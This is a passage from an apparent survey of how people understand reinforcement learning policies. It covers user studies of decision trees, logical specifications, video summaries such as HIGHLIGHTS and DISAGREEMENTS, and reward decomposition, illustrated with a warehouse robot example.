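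A longer horizon should make this kind of checking harder, because the rule then permits more plans and a single bad one makes it unsafe. Siu and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment on a related logic, where people were more accurate at judging whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. The comparison is loose, though, because the earlier participants already knew the logic and had only two answers to choose from. In another study they cite, students on a formal specification course recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63% of the time.

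Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and verifying systems, scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.28). But the 13 participants who knew the field were very confident in their answers, and no less confident when they were wrong. The others were slightly less confident when wrong, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. If a company asks such an expert to approve a robot's rules, the expert's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the rules are safe.

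Neither the length of a specification nor the depth of its nesting significantly predicted whether people judged it correctly. All the specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on the more complex ones. They think stronger influences may have hidden the effect of complexity. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as trees made no significant difference to accuracy either, so unfamiliar symbols cannot have been the whole problem. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) used active learning, a standard teaching method, to try to improve people's checking.

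### Working out an action by hand

Decision trees require less of the reader, who only has to follow one path from the agent's current state to an action. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested this with 15 people, using policies that balance a pole on a moving cart. Each participant worked out the action in five states with a tree, with a list of if-then rules, and with a neural network simplified to make the arithmetic manageable.

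People finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task if given it. Silva and colleagues reported times and ratings but not how many answers were right, so the study is better evidence of what people are willing to work through than of what they understand.

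The readable tree was also converted from the policy that the researchers had trained. For the cart, the conversion barely lowered the score, from 500 to 499.5. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, it lowered the score from 97.9 to −88. Someone could trace the tree for the second task without a mistake and still learn almost nothing about how the original policy lands.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, avoided this problem by training the tree itself as the policy. They also tested accuracy, and used two driving environments: a multi-lane ring road and a more complex simulation of part of the I-94 motorway in Michigan. On the motorway, the policy receives 19 numbers: the car's position, speed and lane, and the distance and speed of the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each of four lanes. It returns an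 acceleration and a steering command. Each branch of the tree ends in a short formula that uses one or a few of these inputs.

The 34 participants received the inputs for a particular moment and calculated the outputs by hand. They did this three times with a tree, three times with the same tree written as a paragraph, and three times with a neural network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with both the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly on any of these measures.

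These advantages appeared on both roads, but the analysis does not show whether the harder environment hurt understanding. Paleja and colleagues compared the three formats with one another on each road, and reported no test of whether people did worse with the same format on the motorway. Even a direct comparison would have been imprecise, with about 17 people per road if the groups were equal.

The task also removes most of what makes a policy hard to understand over time. Participants can get full marks by following the branches and doing the sums correctly, without knowing where the car will be a minute later. Half the conditions included a picture of the surrounding traffic, but it did not significantly improve scores or ratings.

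Participants did not improve with practice either. They were most accurate and fastest on the first of the three calculations. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people grew tired, or that the first calculation was easier because it came early in the drive, when fewer cars were around. The second explanation would be weak evidence that busier states are harder to reason about, but the study's design cannot separate it from fatigue. Paleja and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear how a tree's depth relates to its interpretability, and that harder environments may require trees too large for end-users to interpret comfortably.

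### When the explanation itself gets longer

One way to shorten an explanation is to mention only what is new. A manager replacing one warehouse robot with another might prefer "it works like the old one, except that it recharges earlier" to a complete account. People often use such contrastive explanations. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether they also work for policies.

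Participants first memorised a simple policy for moving through a maze of 20 by 20 squares. The policy, attributed to a player called Alice, was to go up in one half of the maze, go down in the other, and stay put if the way was blocked. Participants then used decision trees to predict the moves of other policies. A complete tree gave an action at the end of every branch. In a contrastive tree, some branches ended in "same as Alice", and the participant had to recall what Alice would do. Small trees had four or five end points and large ones nine or ten.

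| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | No significant difference |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Complete |
| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Complete |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | No significant difference |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, so Narayanan and colleagues relied mainly on response times. Participants responded faster with complete explanations in two of the four conditions. Contrastive explanations were never significantly better on any measure, but their disadvantage disappeared when they were half the size of complete ones, which suggests that brevity compensates for the effort of recalling information from memory.

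Forgetting is unlikely to be the cause, since 98% of participants answered a question about Alice's policy correctly halfway through. Narayanan and colleagues think having to keep a second policy in mind may be responsible, but they did not test this. They also expect contrastive explanations to fare better against complete trees that are too large to follow. All their trees fitted on a screen, whereas the tree in the previous section had 393,000 questions.

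The experiment kept the maze the same while varying the size of the explanations, so it comes close to isolating the effect of length. For complete trees, doubling the number of end points did not lower accuracy. People got 86% and 83% right with the small trees, and 84% and 90% with the large ones. Within this range, people who could read a tree could also manage a longer one. But 36 of the 87 people recruited failed the practice questions twice, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. Many members of the public who receive a decision tree with a new robot would have the same difficulty.

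Text can become unmanageable much sooner. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) built PolicyExplainer, an interactive display that answers questions about why an agent took an action, why it did not take another, and when it takes a given action. They compared it with an existing program that answers the same questions in prose by listing every condition that applies. In the test environment, a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and drives to one of four destinations. This environment has only 500 states: 25 taxi positions, five passenger locations (including the taxi itself) and four destinations.

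Ten graduate students in computer science read explanations from both systems and told the experimenter when they thought they had understood. With the prose, several gave up, complaining that the answers were too long and took too much effort. The researchers had planned to compare completion times but had to drop the plan because the prose averages left out the trials that people abandoned. This omission made the two systems look equal on questions about when the taxi takes an action, where participants averaged 56 seconds with each.

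These trials show that a program can overwhelm well-educated readers by listing everything, even when it is explaining a tiny environment. They do not show that people who saw the visual version understood the policy correctly. All ten participants rated its explanations 6 or 7 out of 7 for ease of understanding, but nobody asked them to predict what the taxi would do. The display also had panels showing states, trajectories and expected rewards, so participants had more information than a shorter answer alone would have given them.

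### Does understanding fall as tasks get longer and environments larger?

Given the arithmetic in the previous section, it is reasonable to expect that policies become harder for people to understand as the number of states or the horizon grows, but direct evidence is scarce. A clean experiment would change only the number of states or only the horizon, and keep the kind of policy, the form of the explanation and the test the same. The experiments that use more than one environment change several things at once.

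The environments compared in these experiments differ in more than size, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, the researchers expected the HIV simulator to be harder than the grid world because actions have more complex effects there. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024), participants used demonstrations, tests and feedback to learn about an agent that made deliveries and another that could travel on a skateboard. The researchers predicted that people would feel they understood the delivery agent better. But the agents were also rewarded for different things, so a gap between them could not be attributed to size. The two roads in the study by Paleja and colleagues differed in policy as well as layout. Sanneman and colleagues found weaker results with colours than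 with grids, and pointed to the way they had displayed the explanation.

Experiments that varied size alone varied the size of the explanation. Siu and colleagues found no significant effect of a specification's complexity, and Narayanan and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with larger complete trees. Both tested a narrow range of sizes and used explanations that covered the whole policy or rule. A summary of a large environment has to leave most of it out, and neither experiment measured the effect of such omissions.

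People already do badly at judging agents in small environments, which is part of the difficulty. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022) showed users how an agent behaved from a varied set of situations in a simple grid world, to help them judge how it would behave in new ones. Users did better with this method than with less varied demonstrations in one of two tasks, but they did not do consistently well with any kind of explanation in either task, even though the environment and the agent's behaviour were both quite simple. Performance this low has little room to fall in a larger environment, so an experiment that finds no difference between sizes may only show that the small version was too hard.

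Enlarging an environment usually also means training a new agent, which may behave differently for reasons unrelated to size. An experimenter could avoid this by using a robot that follows a fixed rule, such as fetching the nearest item, in warehouses of 100 and 400 cells. Viewers who do not know the rule would see the same number of examples from each warehouse, then predict the robot's next destination. To vary the horizon, the same viewers could predict where the robot will be after one, five and twenty steps. The experimenter could then tell whether viewers fail to grasp the rule because the examples cover less of the larger warehouse, or grasp it but lose track when applying it many steps ahead.

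So far, the claim that understanding falls as environments grow and horizons lengthen rests on arithmetic and on experiments about related questions. Those experiments support the narrower conclusion that people struggle when they have to consider many possible courses of events at once, work out plans from rewards, or follow an explanation that lists every case. Larger environments and longer horizons tend to create all of these demands, but a well-chosen rule or picture may spare the user some of them.

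### Why ratings and understanding part

People's ratings of explanations tend to agree with their performance when the explanations differ a great deal. Participants in the study by Paleja and colleagues preferred trees to neural networks and were more accurate with the trees. When explanations differ less, ratings and performance agree less reliably. Siu and colleagues' participants tended to prefer specifications written in English to formulas and trees, but judged the English ones no more accurately.

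One reason is that user ratings and prediction tests measure different things. *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023) had people predict the actions of a car on a three-lane highway and also asked whether they would find the explainable agent useful. A person can find an agent useful because it drives well, regardless of what the explanation adds. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), a study of classifiers, asked users whether an explanation showed the reasons for the system's output, and separately measured how much their predictions improved after seeing explanations. A clear explanation of something the user already expected could deserve a high rating without improving the user's predictions.

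Readers also notice how much effort an explanation takes, but they cannot see what it leaves out. In the four-cell example, the two maps with two colours look equally simple. One gives a nearly correct idea of the rewards and the other gives almost none, but a reader who does not know the true rewards cannot tell which is which. A designer who shortens an explanation until users are happy with it may therefore increase both their ratings and its distortion.

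People also often don't notice that they have misunderstood. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study did not learn during the main test which specifications they had misjudged, and they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Outside the laboratory, a long horizon also delays correction. A supervisor who misunderstands when the warehouse robot recharges may see nothing unusual for hours, and will think the summary explained the robot well until the battery runs low.

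Prior beliefs can make an incomplete explanation feel sufficient. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* reports that many participants in its grid-world experiment assumed an agent that does well in one situation probably does well everywhere. Others assumed that an agent always takes the same action in the same state, which is false of policies that choose actions at random. A few successful demonstrations fit both assumptions, so they give viewers no reason to ask for more.

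How difficult people find a prediction does not always match how quickly they make it. Narayanan and colleagues asked participants to rate the difficulty of each prediction before telling them whether it was correct. When comparing two small trees, participants found the complete one easier but were not significantly faster with it. They were faster with the complete one when both trees were large, but did not find it significantly easier.

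People who score well on a test of understanding may still be unable to use what they learned for a different purpose. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) used counterfactual images to explain agents that play Pac-Man. These images show how the screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. Participants who saw them earned 50% of the available points when describing the agents' strategies, compared with 37% in a similar earlier study of another technique. Yet they were no better at choosing the right agent for a given task. The researchers note that this choice also requires enough knowledge of Pac-Man to judge which strategy suits the task.

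## Showing users selected moments of behaviour

Readers have to interpret decision trees, logical rules and reward maps. Video of an agent at work is easier to understand, which makes it attractive for end-users without technical training. But most footage of a warehouse robot would show it driving down empty aisles, and few people would watch long enough to see it deal with a low battery or a blocked crossing. A program therefore has to select which moments to show, and viewers judge the whole policy from perhaps a minute of video.

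### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, liken the task to sports scouting, in which agencies cut a player's games down to a short video. Their program gives each state an importance score, the gap between the best and the worst action available there:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The junction where the robot must choose between an item and the charger scores 2.8 − (−4.6) = 7.4.

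The program runs the agent in simulation and builds the summary as it goes:

1. At each step, it adds the current state and action to a running record of the latest 40 steps and computes the state's importance.
2. The state earns a place if the summary still has room, or if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring clip so far. In a full summary, that lowest-scoring clip drops out.
3. Ten steps later, the program saves the running record as the new clip, which shows 29 steps before the important state, the state itself and 10 steps after it.
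4. For 50 steps after a state earns a place, the program ignores all other candidates, so that clips do not overlap.

In Amir and Amir's experiments, the program ran 50 simulated games and kept five clips of 40 states each. The program needs little memory, and a designer can run it while the agent is still learning.

The pause in step 4 can make the program miss a more important state. Suppose it selects the junction, which scores 7.4, and 20 steps later the robot reaches a crossing that scores 15. The program ignores the crossing, and the clip of the junction ends before the robot gets there. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* by first recording 10,000 steps of play, then going through the states in order of importance.

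A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, aims for variety by comparing each new state with the most similar state already in the summary, instead of with the lowest-scoring one. Suppose a full summary contains two junctions, scoring 7.4 and 7.0, and a crossing that scores 4. A third junction then scores 7.2. The basic program drops the crossing, leaving three junctions. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV replaces the junction that scored 7.0, which most resembles the new one, and keeps the crossing. The result depends on how similarity between states is measured. Huber and colleagues compared raw screen pixels, which works for a game but would not identify two low-battery emergencies in different aisles as the same kind of event.

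### Choosing between Pacman players

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pacman agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time, with the game score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. They earned ten cents for each correct choice. The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries, one of five random clips and one of the first five clips of play. The latter is roughly what someone would see if they watched an agent until they ran out of time. The second experiment, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

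The table gives odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2.38 means that someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70% of the time with HIGHLIGHTS.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct choice |
|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against the opening clips | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, first experiment | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 3.06 |
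| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents | 4.2 |

The opening clips did so badly partly because they misled people who were comparing the best agent with the worst, which was the easiest pair. Several participants thought the best agent took risks that would soon end its game. A manager who watches a new robot for its first ten minutes could make a similar mistake.

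Variety helped significantly only when participants compared the two weakest agents, whose scores were closest. Participants often mentioned a clip in which ghosts caught the weaker agent, or one in which the stronger agent ate ghosts. They chose based on one or two telling events, which is unreliable even when the choice is right.

In the second experiment, participants chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident, so confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see only a short summary think it sufficient because they do not know what it omits.

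The task was also fairly easy. Participants had to rank two players of a familiar game by skill, which they could do without knowing what either would do in a given situation. The results support showing important moments to someone choosing between agents of different quality, but they are weaker evidence that this would help a worker predict where a robot will turn next.

### Why delayed consequences score low

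The importance score inherits the discount factor from the agent's Q-values. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot faces two decisions. In one, the wrong action breaks an item at once, a loss of 20. In the other, the wrong action leads to a collision 200 steps later, a loss of 100. The second loss counts for

100 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13

so the broken item ranks higher. The collision would rank first only if it came within about 160 steps. With γ = 0.999, it would count for 82 and rank first after all. A user who cares about the collision as much after 200 steps as after two has no reason to accept the agent's discounting, which designers often choose to make training easier. A designer could instead simulate the policy after each possible action and add up the losses without discounting, at the cost of many more simulations.

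Apart from discounting, a mistake also has little effect on the Q-value if the policy would correct it on the next step. Suppose the robot is 50 steps from delivering an item worth 10 points. One step in the wrong direction delays the delivery by two steps and lowers its discounted value from 6.05 to 5.93, an importance of 0.12. Most steps along the route have similarly low importance. The robot's decision to fetch the distant item first may affect the whole episode, but no single step gets a high score.

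A danger that builds up slowly follows a similar pattern. If the robot can turn back to the charger at any time in the next hundred steps, waiting one more step makes almost no difference until its last chance to turn back. The score jumps at that point, so the summary shows a last-minute rescue. The viewer learns how the robot behaves in the emergency but not which earlier choices led to it. Amir and Amir suggest scoring whole trajectories instead of single states, which would help with both cases.

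Even if the program selects the right state, the clip may end too early. If it ends ten steps after the important state, a viewer sees the robot turn but not whether the turn avoids or causes a collision 200 steps later. Adding those 200 steps to one clip would take as much video as the entire five-clip summary.

### Many actions and extreme states

Scoring a state by subtracting the worst action's value from the best makes sense when the agent might plausibly take either action. In Amir and Amir's version of Pacman, the agent had at most four moves. When there are many actions, some are so bad in almost every state that the agent would never take them. If four actions have Q-values of 10, 9.9, 9.8 and −50, the state scores 60, although the choice among the three sensible actions hardly matters.

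Errors in the Q-values make this worse. If nine actions are equally good but the agent's estimates of them vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates averages about three points. With four actions, it averages about two. States with more available actions therefore tend to score higher, even when the actions are equally good.

Huber and colleagues ran into this difficulty with an Atari version of Pacman that has nine actions, some of which overlap. "Left" and "up-left" often do the same thing, for example, and two of their three agents clearly neglected some actions. Because the agents had seldom tried those actions, their Q-values could be arbitrarily low. The researchers replaced the score with the gap between the best and second-best actions:

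I(s) = max Q(s, a) − second-highest Q(s, a)

Scoring a state by the gap between its two best actions solves one problem but can give a critical state a score of zero. If "left" and "up-left" both save Pacman from a ghost and every other action is fatal, the two best actions have the same value, so the gap is zero. No formula based on a single gap handles both cases, though a designer could merge actions with the same effect before computing the score.

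Selecting the highest-scoring moments also fills a summary with extreme situations. Huber and colleagues' five clips covered about 105 of the 10,000 recorded steps, or 1%, and the program chose them for being unusual. A viewer cannot tell from such clips how often these situations occur. Amir and Amir noticed that participants sometimes justified their choices by citing single events, and they recommend that summaries convey how likely each situation is.

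The scores also come from the agent's own estimates, so a poorly trained agent may give low scores to situations that a person would consider important. A robot that never learned how bad an empty battery is would give the junction a low score, and the summary would leave it out. Huang and colleagues hoped that users would notice such gaps in a set of critical states, but their participants rarely did.

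### Other reasons to show a moment

A program can choose moments by criteria other than importance. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* defines several, using data that an agent collects as it learns:

- Frequency: how often the agent has visited the state.
- Certainty: how consistently the agent picks the same action there. If it has used all four actions equally often, the measure of uncertainty is 1. If it has chosen one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, the measure is 0.12.
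- Value: whether the state is at least as good as every state that can follow it (a maximum), or at least as bad (a minimum).
- Sequence: a likely path from a minimum to a maximum, which shows how the agent gets from a difficult situation to a favourable one.

The researchers tested these criteria on three agents that play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then jumps across floating logs to reach a lilypad. One agent played well, and another saw cars from so far away that it became overcautious. The third received such a large penalty for drowning that it never reached a lilypad. After watching summaries of all three, participants rated how far each could get in the game and how much help it needed. The analysis included 77 people, each of whom saw six of eleven kinds of summary.

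The table shows how far participants' relative ratings of the three agents differed from the agents' actual performance. Zero means a perfect match and 1 means the greatest possible difference.

| What the summary showed | Levels the agents can reach | Help they need |
|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Frequent situations | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent situations | 0.92 | 0.03 |
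| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One clip of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence from a minimum to a maximum | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Summaries of frequent situations gave people an almost perfect idea of which agents could get far, but a very poor idea of which needed help. Summaries of infrequent situations had the opposite effect. Summaries split evenly between the two worked well for both questions. Showing only minima made the agents look equally bad. The summary with one clip of each kind did poorly and left people the least confident. The researchers think its variety confused people, and its many rare or uncertain moments made the agents look worse than they were.

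Participants were more confident with the single sequence than with any other summary, though it lasted at most 80 steps, compared with 84 for four ordinary clips. A continuous stretch of behaviour shows an agent working towards a goal, which may matter more in long tasks than in Frogger.

None of the summaries properly conveyed the third agent's problem. Participants thought it needed practice everywhere, but its main difficulty was getting onto the logs. It avoided the river so strongly that it never drowned in 2,000 test games, so no clip could show it falling in. Most of its deaths happened on the road. Participants also believed they were watching human players, so they may have assumed that every player wanted to cross the river.

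### Where two agents disagree

Watching a summary of each agent may not be enough to choose between two of them. The same states will often be important for two good agents, and the agents will often act alike in them, so their summaries may look the same even if the agents differ almost everywhere else. If the summaries differ, the viewer still does not know what one agent would have done in the situations shown for the other.

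*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) describes DISAGREEMENTS, a program that compares two agents by finding situations where they choose different actions. One agent, the leader, acts in a simulation, and at each step the program also checks which action the other agent would choose. When the choices differ, the second agent takes over for a few steps, and the program records where it ends up. The program then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the leader. Afterwards, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

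Two agents may disagree in thousands of states, and many of the disagreements are trivial. One car overtakes on the left and another on the right, and a few seconds later they are in the same place. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by their outcomes:

importance = |V(end of the leader's path) − V(end of the other agent's path)|

V is the sum of the two agents' valuations of a state, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the agents value the end of the leader's path at 0.9 and 0.8, and the end of the other path at 0.4 and 0.5, the importance is 1.7 − 0.9 = 0.8.

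This formula favours cases in which both agents assign a higher value to the end of the same path, so it can hide differences in priorities. If a fast car values the ends of the two paths at 0.9 and 0.4, and a cautious car values them at 0.4 and 0.9, each path's values sum to 1.3 and the importance is zero. But a buyer choosing between speed and caution would want to see that disagreement.

In the first experiment, 74 people compared Frogger agents that scored about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000 points. Those who saw separate HIGHLIGHTS summaries struggled to identify the better agent, even when it scored twice as many points. Many thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs. People who saw where the agents disagreed did significantly better on all three pairs.

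In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two cars on a simulated motorway gave higher priority to a particular goal, such as keeping its distance. Disagreement summaries did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of cars, but largely by luck. The HIGHLIGHTS clips of a car trained to keep its distance happened to show it only in the bottom lane, which the other car preferred. In another comparison, the disagreement clips happened to show a car driving fast with no traffic ahead, so it seemed to give distance a lower priority than it did. With only five clips in a summary, such coincidences can give people a false idea of an agent's priorities.

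The method also needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and access to both agents' Q-values. The second agent followed its own policy for only 5 steps in Frogger and 10 on the motorway. Later events did not appear in the video and affected the ranking only through the agents' own value estimates.

### Adding saliency maps to the clips

Huber and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help viewers when added to selected clips. They trained three Pacman agents with different rewards. One was rewarded for the normal game score, one only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty for getting caught by a ghost. Each of their 134 participants saw either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without the saliency map overlaid in green.

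In one task, participants chose the better player from each of the three possible pairs of agents. In another, they selected up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones.

| Clips | Better player chosen | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random, with maps | 65% | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 70% | 2.5 |
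| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with maps | 71% | 2.55 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first task. Without maps, participants did significantly better with the selected clips than with random ones in both tasks. Adding maps did not significantly improve either score. With random clips, participants who saw the maps were worse at naming the important objects, but the researchers tested only for improvements.

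Participants rarely used the maps. Fewer than a third of their explanations in the object task mentioned the green areas, and even fewer did in the task of choosing between players. Some participants found the overlay hard to follow in a moving picture, and others did not know how to interpret it. An agent's attention was spread across the screen when it had not yet learned what mattered, but people in pilot studies thought such an agent was good because it seemed to be taking in more information.

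The maps may still have helped participants describe the agents' strategies in their own words. Those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with maps scored 2.13, against 1.50 without maps, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). People who saw the maps were more likely to mention that an agent paid attention mainly to its immediate surroundings, while the selected clips helped people recognise its goals. Other researchers have combined clips with reward decomposition, which breaks down an action's expected reward by source.

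### What viewers infer about the rest

All these methods leave viewers to guess how the agent behaves in the states they have not seen. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* makes that guess part of the problem. If M is a model of how the viewer generalises, the designer should choose the k examples T that

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π)

Here π is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer of type M would reconstruct from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

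The researchers modelled two ways that viewers might predict an agent's behaviour from examples. A viewer modelled with imitation learning expects the agent to act as it did in similar states, so the examples must be varied enough that every unseen state resembles one of them. A viewer modelled with inverse reinforcement learning infers the agent's priorities and predicts the actions that would serve them, and so benefits more from examples that show how the agent trades one priority off against another.

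For the experiment with people, the researchers picked summaries and test questions that showed the contrast clearly. This is how often simulated viewers predicted the agent's action correctly:

| Environment and summary | Simulated copier | Simulated goal-inferrer |
|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment, summary for copiers | 67% | 33% |
| HIV treatment, summary for goal-inferrers | 33% | 78% |
| Grid world, summary for copiers | 78% | 22% |
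| Grid world, summary for goal-inferrers | 11% | 100% |

A summary that suits one type of viewer can thus make the other type less accurate than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for HIV treatment and 20% of the time in the grid world.

The 147 participants only partly fitted these models. For HIV treatment, 78% described something like copying, such as looking for the most similar blood test, and only one person described inferring a goal. They predicted 45% of actions correctly with the summary designed for copiers and 33% with the one designed for people who infer goals. In the grid world, 27% described inferring goals, 15% described copying, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. The choice of summary made little difference there, as participants predicted 38% of actions correctly with one and 37% with the other.

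In the grid world, how people reasoned mattered more than which summary they saw. Those who described inferring goals were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% of the time for those who described copying. The groups had only 20 and 11 people. Participants also chose their own approach, so those who were better at the task may have been more likely to think about goals. Some participants used features that neither model included. For example, some decided that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it navigated only by tile colour.

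The researchers suggest that people copy the examples when a domain is unfamiliar, as HIV treatment was to most participants. If so, someone may need a different summary after a month of working with an agent. The researchers also recommend involving users in choosing examples, since people differ even within one domain.

### How many examples convey a goal

If a viewer infers an agent's goals from its behaviour, one can calculate which examples are worth showing. This is a problem in machine teaching, the study of how to choose examples that teach a known learner a particular thing. The researchers used SCOT, an existing algorithm that treats each demonstrated choice as a constraint on the agent's possible rewards.

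The junction illustrates how this works. Suppose a viewer knows that a delivery is worth 10 points but not how bad a dead battery is. The robot gives up a delivery worth 5.9 and turns right for two worth 2.8 in total, which avoids a dead battery ten steps later. With γ = 0.9, the penalty P must therefore satisfy

2.8 ≥ 5.9 − 0.35P

so P is at least 9. Now suppose the viewer sees the robot with one item left to deliver. It can deliver the item in 5 steps with a 10% risk of running out of power at that point, or recharge first and deliver it safely in 15. The robot takes the risk, which means that

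5.3 − 0.059P ≥ 2.1

so P is at most about 55. The two examples together place the penalty between 9 and 55. The true value is 30.

More clips of the same junction would add no information, because they all give the same lower limit. SCOT looks for the smallest set of trajectories that imposes the same constraints as the full policy. With only two kinds of reward, one lower and one upper limit are enough, however many states the warehouse has. More kinds of reward create more trade-offs, which require more examples.

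This makes goals appealing to convey in a large environment. In the grid world, 24 states, shown as six routes of four steps each, were enough for the simulated goal-inferrer to answer every test question. The simulated copier kept improving as the summary grew to 60 states, on a grid of only 81 squares.

But the calculation assumes a viewer who draws every valid conclusion from each example and plans perfectly. The participants who reported inferring goals still got a third of their predictions wrong on a 9 by 9 grid. The method also assumes that the agent acts optimally for some set of rewards. If the robot turned right at the junction because of a faulty sensor, the viewer would confidently draw a false conclusion about how heavily its rewards penalise an empty battery.

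### Showing the agent somewhere unfamiliar

A summary drawn from an agent's normal operation gives users little information about how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. A robot trained in one half of a warehouse may follow almost the same route every day, and no selection of clips from those days will show what it does when someone starts it in the other half.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* addresses this by showing viewers how the agent behaves in parts of the environment it rarely visits. The program pauses the agent at a random moment, and a second policy steers it to one of these parts. The original policy then takes over again, and the viewer watches what it does. The second policy steers the agent with ordinary actions, which guarantees that the agent can actually reach the state. Starting the agent directly in a random state would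 be simpler, but many states in a simulator could never occur in practice.

The researchers tested the method in a grid world of four connected rooms. In the first task, the agent had trained starting from one room and usually failed when it started in another. Participants watched ten clips, then saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. One of the two wrong videos came from a policy that always succeeded. In the second task, participants predicted whether an agent would succeed from various starting points.

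| Clips | Chose the right video | Predicted success or failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 63% |
| Critical states | 15% | 64% |
| Unfamiliar states | 36% | 69% |

Each figure for the first task comes from ten people, and each for the second from 17 to 21. The advantage in the first task was statistically significant, but 36% is barely better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time. More strikingly, people who watched the other clips did worse than if they had guessed. They had seen the agent succeed repeatedly in the room it knew, and many probably picked the video in which it succeeded.

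The three groups did not differ significantly in the second task. The agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms. If the questions covered the rooms equally, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 75% of the time, more often than any of the groups.

The rooms were also simple enough for the researchers to write a steering policy by hand that reached every part of the grid equally often. Designers of larger systems would not have this advantage. In a large warehouse, ten clips chosen that evenly would mostly show situations that no user will encounter. The paper suggests that a user who knows which unfamiliar situations are likely could have the program steer the agent towards them.

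## Explaining an action by the future it is meant to bring about

Clips show what an agent does in a few situations, but viewers have to guess why. If a user asks why the warehouse robot turned right at the junction, an explanation could instead give the robot's prediction that it will recharge and deliver two items after turning right, whereas a left turn would leave it stranded.

### Splitting the Q-value by kind of reward

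The two Q-values at the junction, −4.6 for left and 2.8 for right, tell a user which turn the robot prefers but not what it expects to gain or lose. Reward decomposition keeps a separate Q-value for each kind of reward:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest sum. Van Seijen and colleagues introduced this design in 2017 to speed up learning, and in 2019 Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed showing the parts to users.

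Suppose the robot also loses points when it holds up workers, which happens more often near the charger:

| Kind of reward | Left | Right | Right minus left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 5.9 | 2.8 | −3.1 |
| Dead battery | −10.5 | 0 | +10.5 |
| Delayed workers | −0.5 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Total | −5.1 | 1.6 | +6.7 |

The robot turns right although it expects to earn less from deliveries and to delay more people. Saulières describes a shorter version of this comparison, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Here the battery advantage is enough by itself, since 10.5 is more than the two disadvantages combined (3.1 + 0.7).

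Each part must describe the policy that the robot actually follows. Suppose the designer trains the delivery part as if, from the next step on, the robot would pursue only deliveries. That robot would turn right, turn straight back and deliver the nearby item after seven steps. The table would then show 4.8 instead of 2.8, based on a delivery that the real robot will never make.

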